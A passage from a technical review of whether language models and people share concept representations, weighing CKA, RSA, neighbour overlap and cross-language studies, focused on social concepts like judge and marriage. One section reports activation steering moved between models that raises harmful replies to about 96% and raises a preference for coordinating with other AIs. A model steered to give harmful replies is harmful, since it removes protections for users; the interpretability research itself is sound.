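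| Claim about two models | What it would mean for *judge* |
|---|---|
| The concept is readable in both | A probe trained on each model picks out passages about judges |
| They agree on neighbours | In both, the words nearest to *judge* are, say, *magistrate* and *court* |
| They agree on distances | In both, *judge* is, say, twice as far from *plumber* as from *lawyer* |
| A direction carries over | A direction found in one model steers the other towards writing about judges |

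Most of the evidence so far supports only the claim that these concepts can be read from different models. Zhang and Ashley, for example, read trade-secret factors from three models, but they trained separate classifiers for each model, so their result doesn't show whether the models arrange the factors in the same way.

The claims get stronger down the table, except that directions may carry over between models even if distances do not match. Activations in different models usually have different numbers of dimensions, so a researcher has to fit a map between the models before moving a direction across, and that map can stretch some directions more than others. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "similarity" to mean shared neighbours. They reserve "alignment" for shared coordinates, which let a readout learned in one setting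 work in another without refitting.

### Three measures of agreement

Neighbour overlap takes each item *i* (a word or a sentence, say), lists its *k* nearest items in models A and B, and counts how many are on both lists:

overlap = average over all items of |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

It ignores how far away the neighbours are.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distance between every pair of items in each of two models and correlates the two lists of distances. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to the vectors that models look up for each word fragment before any processing. They sampled 20,000 fragments and correlated the cosine similarities between them across models. The correlations were generally high between GPT-2 models but low for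 Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models have a second set of vectors for choosing the next fragment, and only this second set gave high correlations. All the comparisons were between models in the same family, which share a vocabulary and probably much of their training data.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*, with one row per item. After subtracting each column's average,

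CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. It gives most weight to the directions along which the items differ most.

### Two invented models

Suppose two models place four words in three dimensions.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| *judge* | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
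| *defendant* | (−1, 0, 0) | (−4, 0, 0) |
| *oak* | (0, 4, 8) | (0, 1, 8) |
| *river* | (0, −4, 8) | (0, −1, 8) |

In model A, *judge* and *defendant* are 2 units apart, and *oak* and *river* are 8 apart. In model B, *judge* and *defendant* are 8 apart, and *oak* and *river* are 2 apart. Every other pair of these words is 9 apart in both models. Each word therefore has the same nearest neighbour in both models, even though model B places *judge* and *defendant* much farther apart than model A does.

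| Measure | Score | Average over all 24 ways of matching the words |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | 1 | 0.33 |
| CKA | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| RSA | 0.08 | 0 |

CKA is high because both models have a wide gap between the courtroom and the countryside, which accounts for most of the variation. RSA is close to 0 because the one distance that stands out, 2, is between a different pair of words in each model. Every direction in model A would still have an exact counterpart in model B, because multiplying A's first coordinate by 4 and dividing its second by 4 gives B.

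The last column gives the average score over all 24 ways of matching A's words to B's, including wrong matches such as A's *judge* with B's *river*. Wrong matches still give an average CKA above 0.6, so 0.82 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Four of the 24 matchings make the models identical on every measure, including one that pairs *judge* with *oak* and *defendant* with *river*. Four words are therefore too few for any of the measures to establish that these two models agree.

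### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data, and on text or images are converging on one statistical model of reality. For their main evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. More capable models agreed more on which picture-caption pairs were most similar to each other.

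*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two things can inflate similarity scores as models grow. Larger models have wider activations, and when activations are wide relative to the number of items, CKA is well above 0 even for unrelated data. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every pair of layers across two models and report the highest score, so for models with 24 and 32 layers, a high score could arise by chance in any of 768 comparisons.

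Their remedy is the same kind of rematching as with the four words. They shuffled which caption went with which picture, repeated the whole analysis many times (including the search for the best layers), and set a threshold *c* that unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

max((*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), 0),

where *s* is the raw score. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

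Gröger and colleagues then compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. CKA rose steadily with the language model's capability before calibration, but calibration reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on distances, even between nearby items. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker claim that models converge on which items are near each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

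These correlations measure whether agreement grows with capability, not how much agreement there is. A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, so the result removes much of the evidence for global convergence without disproving that convergence occurs. Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects every item. On the same kind of data, this overlap also tended to rise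 with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968 across 204 pairs of models.

They then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed. A link of length *d*_A in one model and *d*_B in the other, after rescaling, counted as

exp(−|log *d*_A − log *d*_B| / *t*).

With *t* = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts as 0.39 of a link, and with *t* = 0.01 it counts as almost nothing. The average scores for neighbours and trees fell to 39% and 35% of their original values at *t* = 0.1, and to about 6% at *t* = 0.01. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only shrink, but the rise in scores with capability also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

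*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that comparing minimum spanning trees adds less than it seems to, because the overlap between trees is mostly nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the trend in CKA disappears. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions the activations effectively fill, which varies from layer to layer. Calibrating the best match over all layers subtracts roughly the largest of these chance levels, even if the best match was in a different layer. Across three sizes of the original LLaMA model, this calibration turned a rising trend (a rank correlation of 0.68 with size) into a falling one (−0.85). When they fixed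 the layer in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction in all four model families they tested. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

Their data also show that such trends are fragile. In the BLOOMZ family, the trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, but preparing the same activations differently changed them to −1.00 and −0.92. Even the rise in neighbour overlap, which every study so far had confirmed, can depend on a technical choice unrelated to reality.

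*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found, according to Shi and colleagues, that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets. In Shi and colleagues' own test, the median overlap among the ten nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. This is partly because the ten nearest pictures in a large collection are much more alike than those in a small one, so matching them depends on finer distinctions. When *k* grew in proportion to the collection, overlap stayed roughly stable. Chance overlap also falls as the collection grows. Fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched in the large collection, but that was about 14 times the chance level, compared with about 2 times in the small one.

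Models with the same design and data did not show this collapse. Shi and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, that differed in their random starting points, and the overlap hardly changed with the size of the collection. Models can therefore share fine structure as well as coarse, but the clearest case involves models that are alike in nearly every other way.

Shi and colleagues bring these results together in the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. They order tests of agreement between models by which tests imply others. Agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which in turn implies agreement on both neighbours and spanning trees, but neither of those two implies the other. According to the hypothesis, two models share the set of tests they pass, and the rival studies disagree because they used different tests. This half of the hypothesis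 is more a way of sorting evidence than a prediction about models.

Shi and colleagues also make predictions about training. They trained pairs of small linear networks to compress data and rebuild it. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data the networks had. With weight decay, a common setting that keeps a network's weights small, the pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. The data came from the same source in both cases, so networks can fail to agree even when there is a common structure to find. Real language models are much more complicated, and several of the predictions failed in larger networks trained on images.

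### Untrained models

Shuffling tests whether two models agree more than they would by chance, but it can't show that the agreement comes from training. Testing that requires a comparison with untrained models, which have the same design but random values. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and then compared untrained versions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) made the same comparison for one pair of models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, using a few dozen words.

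| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | Neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Usama and Chang conclude that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, start out alike because of their design and that training makes them less alike. This seriously weakens the case for treating a high CKA between trained models as a sign that they have learned to represent the same reality.

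But design alone can't determine which of 800 problems are alike, because that information has to come from the problems. An untrained model spreads its attention almost evenly over the text, so its final activation is probably something like a scrambled average of all the words. Two problems that share many words would then get similar activations in any untrained model. Barenholtz's averages of static word vectors are similar, and they also contained a surprising amount of structure.

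This would also explain why the two studies disagree about neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit used single words, chosen so that related ones looked different, which left untrained models little basis for sharing neighbours. Trained models shared three to six times as many. The high CKA for untrained models in that study is probably an artefact, since chance CKA is high when there are few items and the activations fill many dimensions. Cárdenas Piepereit instead attributes the CKA result to a few very large values in the trained activations, which dominate CKA but hardly affect neighbour overlap.

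On this reading, untrained models share a structure because they all group texts by shared words, and training replaces this with a weaker similarity based on something the models have learned. Comparing total scores can't show this change. A better test would check whether trained models group passages that mean the same thing in different words, and whether untrained models fail to.

Usama and Chang also found that the similarity between models depends on depth. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained to predict correctness in one model did so in another with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%. Removing the information the probe used changed at most 5.5% of answers on average. Models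 therefore seem to have more in common in how they represent a problem than in how they arrive at an answer.

Doshi and colleagues offer an explanation of why agreement varies with depth. They created pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract rules but different words and different rules for combining them. The best way to predict the next word in such a language is to work from the words up to the abstract structure and then back down to a word. Translations should therefore have the most similar representations in the middle layers, and in trained models they did, even when two models had each seen only one of the languages. Models can thus come to share neighbours without sharing any text, provided that their texts have the same hidden structure, which Doshi and colleagues built into these languages.

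A single model trained on both languages represented them along the same directions only if enough of its training sentences mixed the two.

### How context moves a concept

The word *credit* has different activations in a sentence about its emotional associations than in one about a typical situation. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, asked whether context moves words in the same way in different models. They studied 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For a word *w*, they measured the shift

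φ(*w*) = *r*(*w* in a context) − *r*(*w* in a neutral context),

where *r* is the word's activation. The neutral prompt only asked the model to think of the concept. Five others directed it to the concept's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or place in general knowledge.

Context shifted different words in different directions. In the four models Hu and colleagues examined most closely, no single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in the shifts. Yet the pattern of shifts was similar across models. They compared each model with the most capable one, Qwen2.5-32B, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) calibrated by Gröger and colleagues' method. Agreement with Qwen2.5-32B rose with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.779), but not significantly with the number of parameters (0.314).

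They also used Qwen2.5-7B to help predict how a new word would move in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the known shifts of other words in Llama, giving more weight to words that moved similarly to the new word in Qwen. This worked better than using shuffled weights, which gave predictions close to useless. The test is demanding because a tendency for all words to shift together would not help predict how each word differs from the average.

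The paper also compares how models arrange words within one context. In this respect, language models resembled each other much more closely than they resembled static word vectors such as GloVe. Scrambling the words in the prompts also reduced the language models' agreement. Hu and colleagues conclude that which words occur together does not alone explain the agreement.

This conclusion is justified for the simple statistics in static vectors, but neither control rules out that language models share more complicated patterns from the same text. The untrained baseline also undermines these results less than it might seem to, because the prompts for one context differ only in the word itself. Shared wording therefore can't easily produce agreement the way it may have with Usama and Chang's long problems.

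The link with capability is weaker evidence. It rests on 16 models, five of which are smaller versions of the reference model. The low scorers include older models such as Llama 2, which differ from Qwen2.5 in training data as well as ability, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Still, their study is the best evidence in this group that models share learned structure, because it uses calibrated scores, compares language models directly and includes predictions about new words.

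### Moving a direction to another model

If models share structure, a direction found in one should be useful in another. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested this with eleven concepts and three chat models. They ran the same texts through a source model and a target model, recorded the activations in tables *S* and *T*, and found the matrix *M* that made *SM* as close as possible to *T*. They then multiplied a steering vector from the source model by *M* and added the result to the target model's activations.

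Llama-2-7B gave no harmful replies to a set of test requests without steering, but 96% of its replies were harmful when it was steered with a vector from Qwen2-7B. Steering it with its own vector did not produce a higher rate.

But this success was almost guaranteed, because in the main experiment Huang and colleagues fitted *M* on the same texts that defined the concept. Suppose the steering vector is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless texts. If *M* correctly maps each text's activation from the source model to the target model, it also maps the source's difference to the target's, so the transferred vector is the target's own steering vector. With fewer texts than dimensions, the fit is usually perfect, and it would be even if the source's activations were random numbers. A random *M* did not work, which shows that the map matters but not that the models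 have anything in common.

Fitting *M* on texts about a different concept avoids this problem. The table gives the share of harmful replies for each of the two source models.

| Target model | No steering | Own vector | Map fitted on harm texts | Map fitted on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

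The average falls from 94% to 51%, which is still far above the unsteered rate. A map learned from unrelated material therefore carries some of the direction across, which is evidence of shared structure. Results with unrelated maps varied among the other concepts. With such a map, the probability that Llama-2-7B gave to answers in favour of coordinating with other AIs rose from 30% to about 80%, slightly more than with its own vector (75%). But Qwen2-7B's fear score, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose only from 3.20 to 3.48 and 3.36, compared with 6.26 with its own vector. The harm vector may work by making the target model more likely to comply rather than by conveying the concept of harm.

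Lee and colleagues fitted their map on 100,000 word fragments, without using texts about the concept. They used it to move steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion-parameter version. Leaving out texts about the concept makes the design fairer, but the method requires the models to share a vocabulary, so it can't show that unrelated models share directions.

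Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert a model's whole activation for a question into the matching activation in a different make of model. For three pairs of models with similar designs, the network picked out the right question from 20 new ones 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. For FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions, it did no better than guessing.

Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the converted activations into the receiving model while it generated text, and checked whether the text resembled that model's own activation for the original question more than its activations for the other 19. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, this worked in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), and in none when the inserted activation came from the wrong question. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047) and came from only ten questions. The method never worked for the two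 pairs in which Mistral-7B was the receiver, although conversion into Mistral-7B's activations had been just as accurate. These failures may partly reflect where and how the activations were inserted, but they show that accurate conversion does not ensure that one model can use another's activations.

### How many of these concepts were social

Almost none of these studies were designed to examine social concepts. The comparisons of vision and language models used captioned pictures without separating social subjects from natural ones, and Usama and Chang sorted their problems by school subject and difficulty. One of Hu and colleagues' 40-entry word lists includes *welfare*, *credit* and *culture* alongside *nest* and *carpet*, but they did not analyse the social words separately.

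Of the eleven concepts that Huang and colleagues moved between models, harmfulness and fairness are the closest to the moral categories. Most of the others are emotions or chatbot traits such as sycophancy. None of the eleven is an institutional status like *judge* or *contract*.

Even the result for fairness is hard to interpret, because the score was the share of replies containing words such as *women* and *female*, with a lower share counting as fairer. A story in which every doctor is a man would count as perfectly fair as long as it never mentioned women. Qwen2-7B's own fairness vector raised its score from 44% to 50%, while vectors from the other two models lowered it to 42% and 38%. In Llama-2-7B, the largest improvement came from a vector passed through a map fitted on a different concept.

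## Whether social concepts are shared more or less than other concepts

Separately trained models might agree more about gold than about marriage, because gold has the same properties everywhere while marriage depends on local custom and law. But they could also agree more about social concepts than natural ones. Social concepts often get their meaning from related concepts, as *buyer* does from *seller* and *price*, whereas people in different climates live with different plants and weather. To decide between these possibilities, researchers have to measure agreement about social and natural concepts in the same way. Several studies have done this across languages, models or people, but few of the concepts they call social are institutional.

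### Word meanings across languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used static word vectors trained separately on each language and checked whether words and their translations had similar neighbours. Words for numbers, quantities and kin matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Matches were also closer between languages whose speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures or a common history. They propose that some groups of words match better because they have a strong internal structure. For example, *seven* comes between *six* and *eight* in any language that has all three, but no similar order fixes the place of *snake* among the animals.

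Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, asked a similar question about 196 basic words in 81 languages. They used two language models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, each trained on about a hundred languages. They gave each model one word at a time, with no context or indication of the language, and recorded the activation in the last layer. For each group of words, they ranked the distances between words in each language, correlated the rankings for every pair of languages (a form of representational similarity analysis), and subtracted the correlation from 1. The resulting dissimilarity is 0 when two languages rank the distances identically and 1 when the rankings are uncorrelated.

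| Group | Examples from the starting list of 207 words | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociocultural | *green*, *four*, *year*, *cut*, *good* | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Grammar and function | *who*, *this*, *not* | 0.892 | 0.967 |
| Biological core | *blood*, *sleep*, *mother*, *husband* | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Nature and motion | *snake*, *river*, *swim* | 0.924 | 0.977 |

In both models, sociocultural words were arranged most similarly across languages, and nature and motion words least similarly. But the correlations between languages were low, at 0.126 for sociocultural words and 0.076 for nature and motion words in mBERT, and 0.078 and 0.023 in XLM-R-large. Every group's correlation was higher than those from all 2,000 random relabellings of its words, so the languages do share some structure, but most of the ordering differs between languages even for sociocultural words.

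A gap of this size could arise even if languages preserved both kinds of meaning equally well. Suppose that all languages share the same underlying distances, which have variance *V* within a group, and that each language adds random error with variance *N*. The expected correlation between two languages is then

*V* / (*V* + *N*).

With *N* = 1, the mBERT correlations correspond to *V* = 0.144 for sociocultural words and *V* = 0.082 for nature and motion words. The sociocultural group would look more widely shared if its distances simply varied about 1.75 times as much. That is plausible because the group mixes numerals, colours and verbs, and two numerals are probably close together in any language and far from most verbs.

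The direction of the difference is fairly robust. Regrouping the words, which moved 22 of the original 207, narrowed the gap from 0.050 to 0.038 in mBERT and from 0.055 to 0.035 in XLM-R-large. Wang and colleagues also drew equal numbers of words from each group, using an earlier set of mBERT vectors, and the sociocultural words were more alike than the nature words in about 90% of the draws.

Word frequency is a more serious concern. In a separate analysis, Wang and colleagues measured how similar each word's vector was to those of its translations and adjusted for how common the English word is. After the adjustment, the sociocultural and nature groups differed by less than 0.001 in mBERT. They differed by about 0.03 in XLM-R-large, but neither differed clearly from the biological group. This analysis used a different measure of agreement from the main one, so it does not show that the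 main gap would disappear. But attributing that gap to culture is risky until the main analysis is repeated with the same adjustment.

### What the sociocultural group contains

The words labelled "sociocultural" are less social than the label suggests. Of the 60 on the starting list, 26 describe qualities, such as *long* and *wet*, and 19 are actions, such as *squeeze* and *give*. The other 15 are five numerals, five colours, three words for time, *rope* and *road*. None of the 60 names an institution or an office. The closest to the moral categories are *good*, *bad* and *correct*, which can also describe non-moral things such as weather and arithmetic.

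*Wife* and *husband*, the words closest to a legal status, are in the biological group with *liver* and *blood*. They and all the other kinship words stayed there under the second grouping. If kinship words match across languages as well as Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan found, classing them as biological could hide some of the agreement about social roles. The result from Wang and colleagues is therefore mainly about qualities, actions and numerals, and offers almost no evidence about *judge*, *contract* or *citizen*.

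Using one model for many languages creates another problem. Dutch and English both have the word *water*, and a model that receives it without context or a language label must give it the same vector in both. Related languages share many such spellings and fragments of words, so some of their agreement reflects the writing system. Even when translations are spelled completely differently, the same network processes both, and its training may have pushed them together. The study therefore can't show that a model trained only on Tamil would agree with one trained only on Finnish. The separately trained vectors of the 2020 study suit that question better, although they are much simpler than language models.

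Wang and colleagues also found that sociocultural words differed more between languages from distant places. After an adjustment for how closely related the languages were, dissimilarity rose by 0.011 in mBERT and 0.008 in XLM-R-large for each standard deviation of distance. The effect did not appear consistently in the other word groups. Neighbouring peoples borrowing each other's ways of classifying things could explain it, but the adjustment is questionable. It is based on how similar basic words sound, and in one of the paper's examples it places Icelandic closer to Marathi, an Indian language, than to Scots, which is Germanic like Icelandic. If the measure is wrong for other pairs too, some of the apparent effect of geography may come from common ancestry.

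### One word for marriage and several laws

*Marriage* was not on the list, but it illustrates how a word could score high even though the rules behind it differ a good deal between countries. The word probably has similar neighbours in most European languages, such as the words for *wedding*, *husband*, *family* and *divorce*. In France, a couple must marry before a civil official for the marriage to be legal, while in England a Church of England wedding is enough. The Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001, and many other countries have never done so.

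Comparing languages can't reveal all of these differences, because languages and legal systems don't correspond one to one. French is the language of the law in both France and Senegal, but Senegalese law lets a man have up to four wives, unless he has opted for fewer, while French law allows only one spouse at a time. Given the word *mariage* without context, a model produces a single activation for both institutions. Switzerland, by contrast, publishes its one marriage law in German, French and Italian, so any difference between the Swiss words for marriage would have to come from something other than the law.

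Researchers could use these cases to test whether a model represents the legal status of marriage or only the words associated with it. They could write passages in French about a man who already has a wife and holds a wedding with a second woman, setting some in Dakar and others in Lyon. The second marriage can be valid in Senegal but not in France. Other passages could describe one Swiss wedding in three languages. If the model represents legal marriage, a probe's reading for *married* should change between Dakar and Lyon but not between the Swiss versions. A probe that tracks wedding vocabulary would give much the same reading in both cities.

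An average over many words would also hide a disagreement about a single status. A group of 60 words has 1,770 pairs, and any one word is in only 59 of them, or 3.3%. The position of *marriage* could therefore differ entirely between two languages and barely change their score. Showing whether a particular status is shared requires reporting that concept separately.

### Topics in pairs of models

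Studies of separately trained models can avoid the problem of a shared network. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues asked whether models arrange features in similar ways and whether the similarity depends on the topic. They ran the same text through two models and matched each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity was most correlated with its own. They kept a match only if the words that most strongly activated each feature had a keyword in common, and they used such keywords to sort features into topics.

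For each topic, they then compared the directions of the matched features using SVCCA, which finds the combinations of directions that correlate best between the two models and averages those correlations. As a baseline, they shuffled the matches within each topic.

| Topic | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Shuffled | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
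| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

People and roles tied with nature in the Pythia models but scored more than twice as high in the Gemma models. Countries, which exist through law and recognition, had the second-highest score in Pythia but did not differ significantly from the shuffled baseline in Gemma (*p* = 0.07). Both social topics scored at least as high as nature in both pairs of models, by margins from 0 to 0.36.

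The Pythia comparison had only 31 features for people and roles, and the Gemma comparison had 36. The table covers one pair of layers from each pair of models. The models in each pair are far from independent, because they come from the same developer and split text into the same fragments. Only 10% to 30% of the matched features typically passed the filters, so a topic that two models represent mostly differently could still get a high score from the few features they share. It would help to compare how many of each topic's features had a good match.

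The category of people and roles also depends on keywords. A feature that responds to *judge* may track courtroom vocabulary or people in general, and finding a matching feature in another model would not show which.

### Hierarchies of organisms, organisations and people

Concepts about different things can also form similar hierarchies. A dolphin is a cetacean and a cetacean is a mammal, just as a newspaper publisher is a media company and a media company is a company. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent such hierarchies similarly for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The hierarchy for people is based on occupation. For example, Lionel Messi is a soccer player and a soccer player is an athlete.

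The researchers learned a separate linear map for each domain and each step of the hierarchy, and used it to find a direction for every parent category. They tested whether each direction identified the right parent for a new item. They also tried to change the model's answer by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's, for example to make the model place an Indian city in Japan.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions identified the right parent for 93% of organisations and 89% of people, but only 72% of organisms and 68% of places. Organisations also had the highest accuracy in the three other models. The tasks were not equally hard, so these results may not mean that models have clearer hierarchies for social categories. The second level of the hierarchy has 21 categories of organisation, 35 of people and 87 of organisms, so a guess is more likely to be right for organisations.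 Some company names also contain a clue to the type of business.

The directions that changed answers were largely specific to a domain. A map learned from one domain could often still pick out parents in another, but interventions based on it succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Sakata and colleagues nevertheless found that the domains had similar shapes when they compared the clouds of category directions using persistent homology. This method records how points join into clusters and loops as the distance for joining them grows, and it doesn't require matching a category in one domain, such as *mammal*, to a category in another, such as *company*. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average distance between the shapes of two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

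That contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two groups were processed differently. Sakata and colleagues put the hierarchical categories through a learned map, averaged them and scaled them to the same length, whereas they took the ordinary nouns directly from the model's activations. The extra processing could make the hierarchical clouds look alike. Relearning the maps with items assigned to random parents would test this. If the resemblance is real, it shows that models sort soccer players and whales into categories in a similar way. It would not show that *soccer player* is a natural kind, because people also invent hierarchies, such as library catalogues.

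### How people define plants, clothes and games

People also differ in how they understand concepts, so disagreement between models may sometimes reflect disagreement between writers. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 people define nine everyday concepts in 100 to 150 characters. They turned each definition into a vector with a model trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. For each concept, they then calculated

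sharedness = 1 − average of (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

over pairs of people, adjusting for the fact that each person appears in many pairs. A score of 1 would mean that all the definitions had the same vector.

| Domain | General concept | Middle level | Specific concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | plant, 0.787 | flower, 0.814 | rose, 0.846 |
| Artefact | clothing, 0.809 | jacket, 0.847 | blazer, 0.833 |
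| Social | game, 0.789 | board game, 0.815 | chess, 0.822 |

Natural concepts averaged 0.816, compared with 0.830 for artefacts and 0.809 for social concepts, so they had no overall advantage. A concept's generality made a bigger difference, with a gap of 0.059 between *plant* and *rose*. A study comparing *institution* with *rose* could therefore mistake an effect of generality for an effect of social dependence.

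Durstewitz and Buehler caution that each cell contains only one concept. Most of the participants were also not native speakers of English, which may have added differences in vocabulary. In a check on the vectors, people chose which of two descriptions better fitted their idea of a concept. The vector of their own definition predicted the choice 63.0% of the time, and the vector of someone else's definition predicted it 60.6% of the time. The vectors thus capture something about the concepts but little about how people's understanding of them differs.

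Games are also an unusual choice for the social domain. Chess is institutional by Searle's standard, since its rules create the moves they govern, but those rules are nearly the same worldwide, so people have less reason to disagree about chess than about citizenship or marriage. Durstewitz and Buehler suggest that disagreement about money or citizenship could make such institutions fragile, but they did not ask anyone to define either term.

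### Models and people on objects and abstract words

There is good evidence that capable models represent objects similarly to one another and to people. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 67 open models descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the matching word, in this case *moon*. Each prompt began with example descriptions paired with the correct words. With 24 examples, Llama-3-70B named the correct object 89% of the time.

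Xu and colleagues then compared how the models arranged the objects. Models that got more than 70% of the words right had similar arrangements, while those below 50% differed from the high scorers and from each other. The closer a model's arrangement was to Llama-3-70B's, the better the model tended to do on other tests of language and reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.83).

Llama-3-70B's activations predicted human judgments better than static word vectors from FastText did. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the activations gave the same choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText and 33% for guessing. On a separate set of word pairs, similarities between activations correlated with people's ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText.

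One would most expect such agreement for objects, since people can see them and describe them in similar ways. The comparison between models did not include a matching set of institutional concepts, although the method would suit them. Many legal words, such as *party*, *will* and *sentence*, also have everyday meanings, and this ambiguity could lower agreement on single words for reasons unrelated to institutions. Using a description instead, such as "a document that says who inherits a person's property", avoids the problem.

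Social concepts also tend to be more abstract than objects, which could distort a comparison between them. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much agreement between people and models depends on concreteness, meaning how closely a word relates to sensory experience. Forty German speakers picked the odd one out from sets of three nouns, covering all 9,880 possible sets from a list of 40. The researchers used these choices to estimate how similar people found each pair of nouns, then compared the estimates with word vectors from five models.

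They then removed from the vectors whatever a linear model could predict from concreteness. This lowered agreement with people's judgments by 20.6% on average. The largest fall was 26%, for word2vec's static vectors, which would take their correlation with people's judgments from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity never lowered agreement by 8% or more.

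Nearly 80% of the agreement between people and models remained after Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness, so something else must account for that remainder. Their conclusion that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions therefore goes too far. They also chose nouns that varied widely in concreteness but were similar in several other properties, which makes concreteness more likely to stand out. The models were old and small, and the vectors for BERT and GPT-2 came from before the models processed any context. Still, removing concreteness reduced agreement by about a fifth, which is more than many of the differences between topics in these studies. A fair test would compare concepts that are similarly concrete, such as *judge* with *tiger* and *citizenship* with *photosynthesis*.

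### Socialness in a study of the brain

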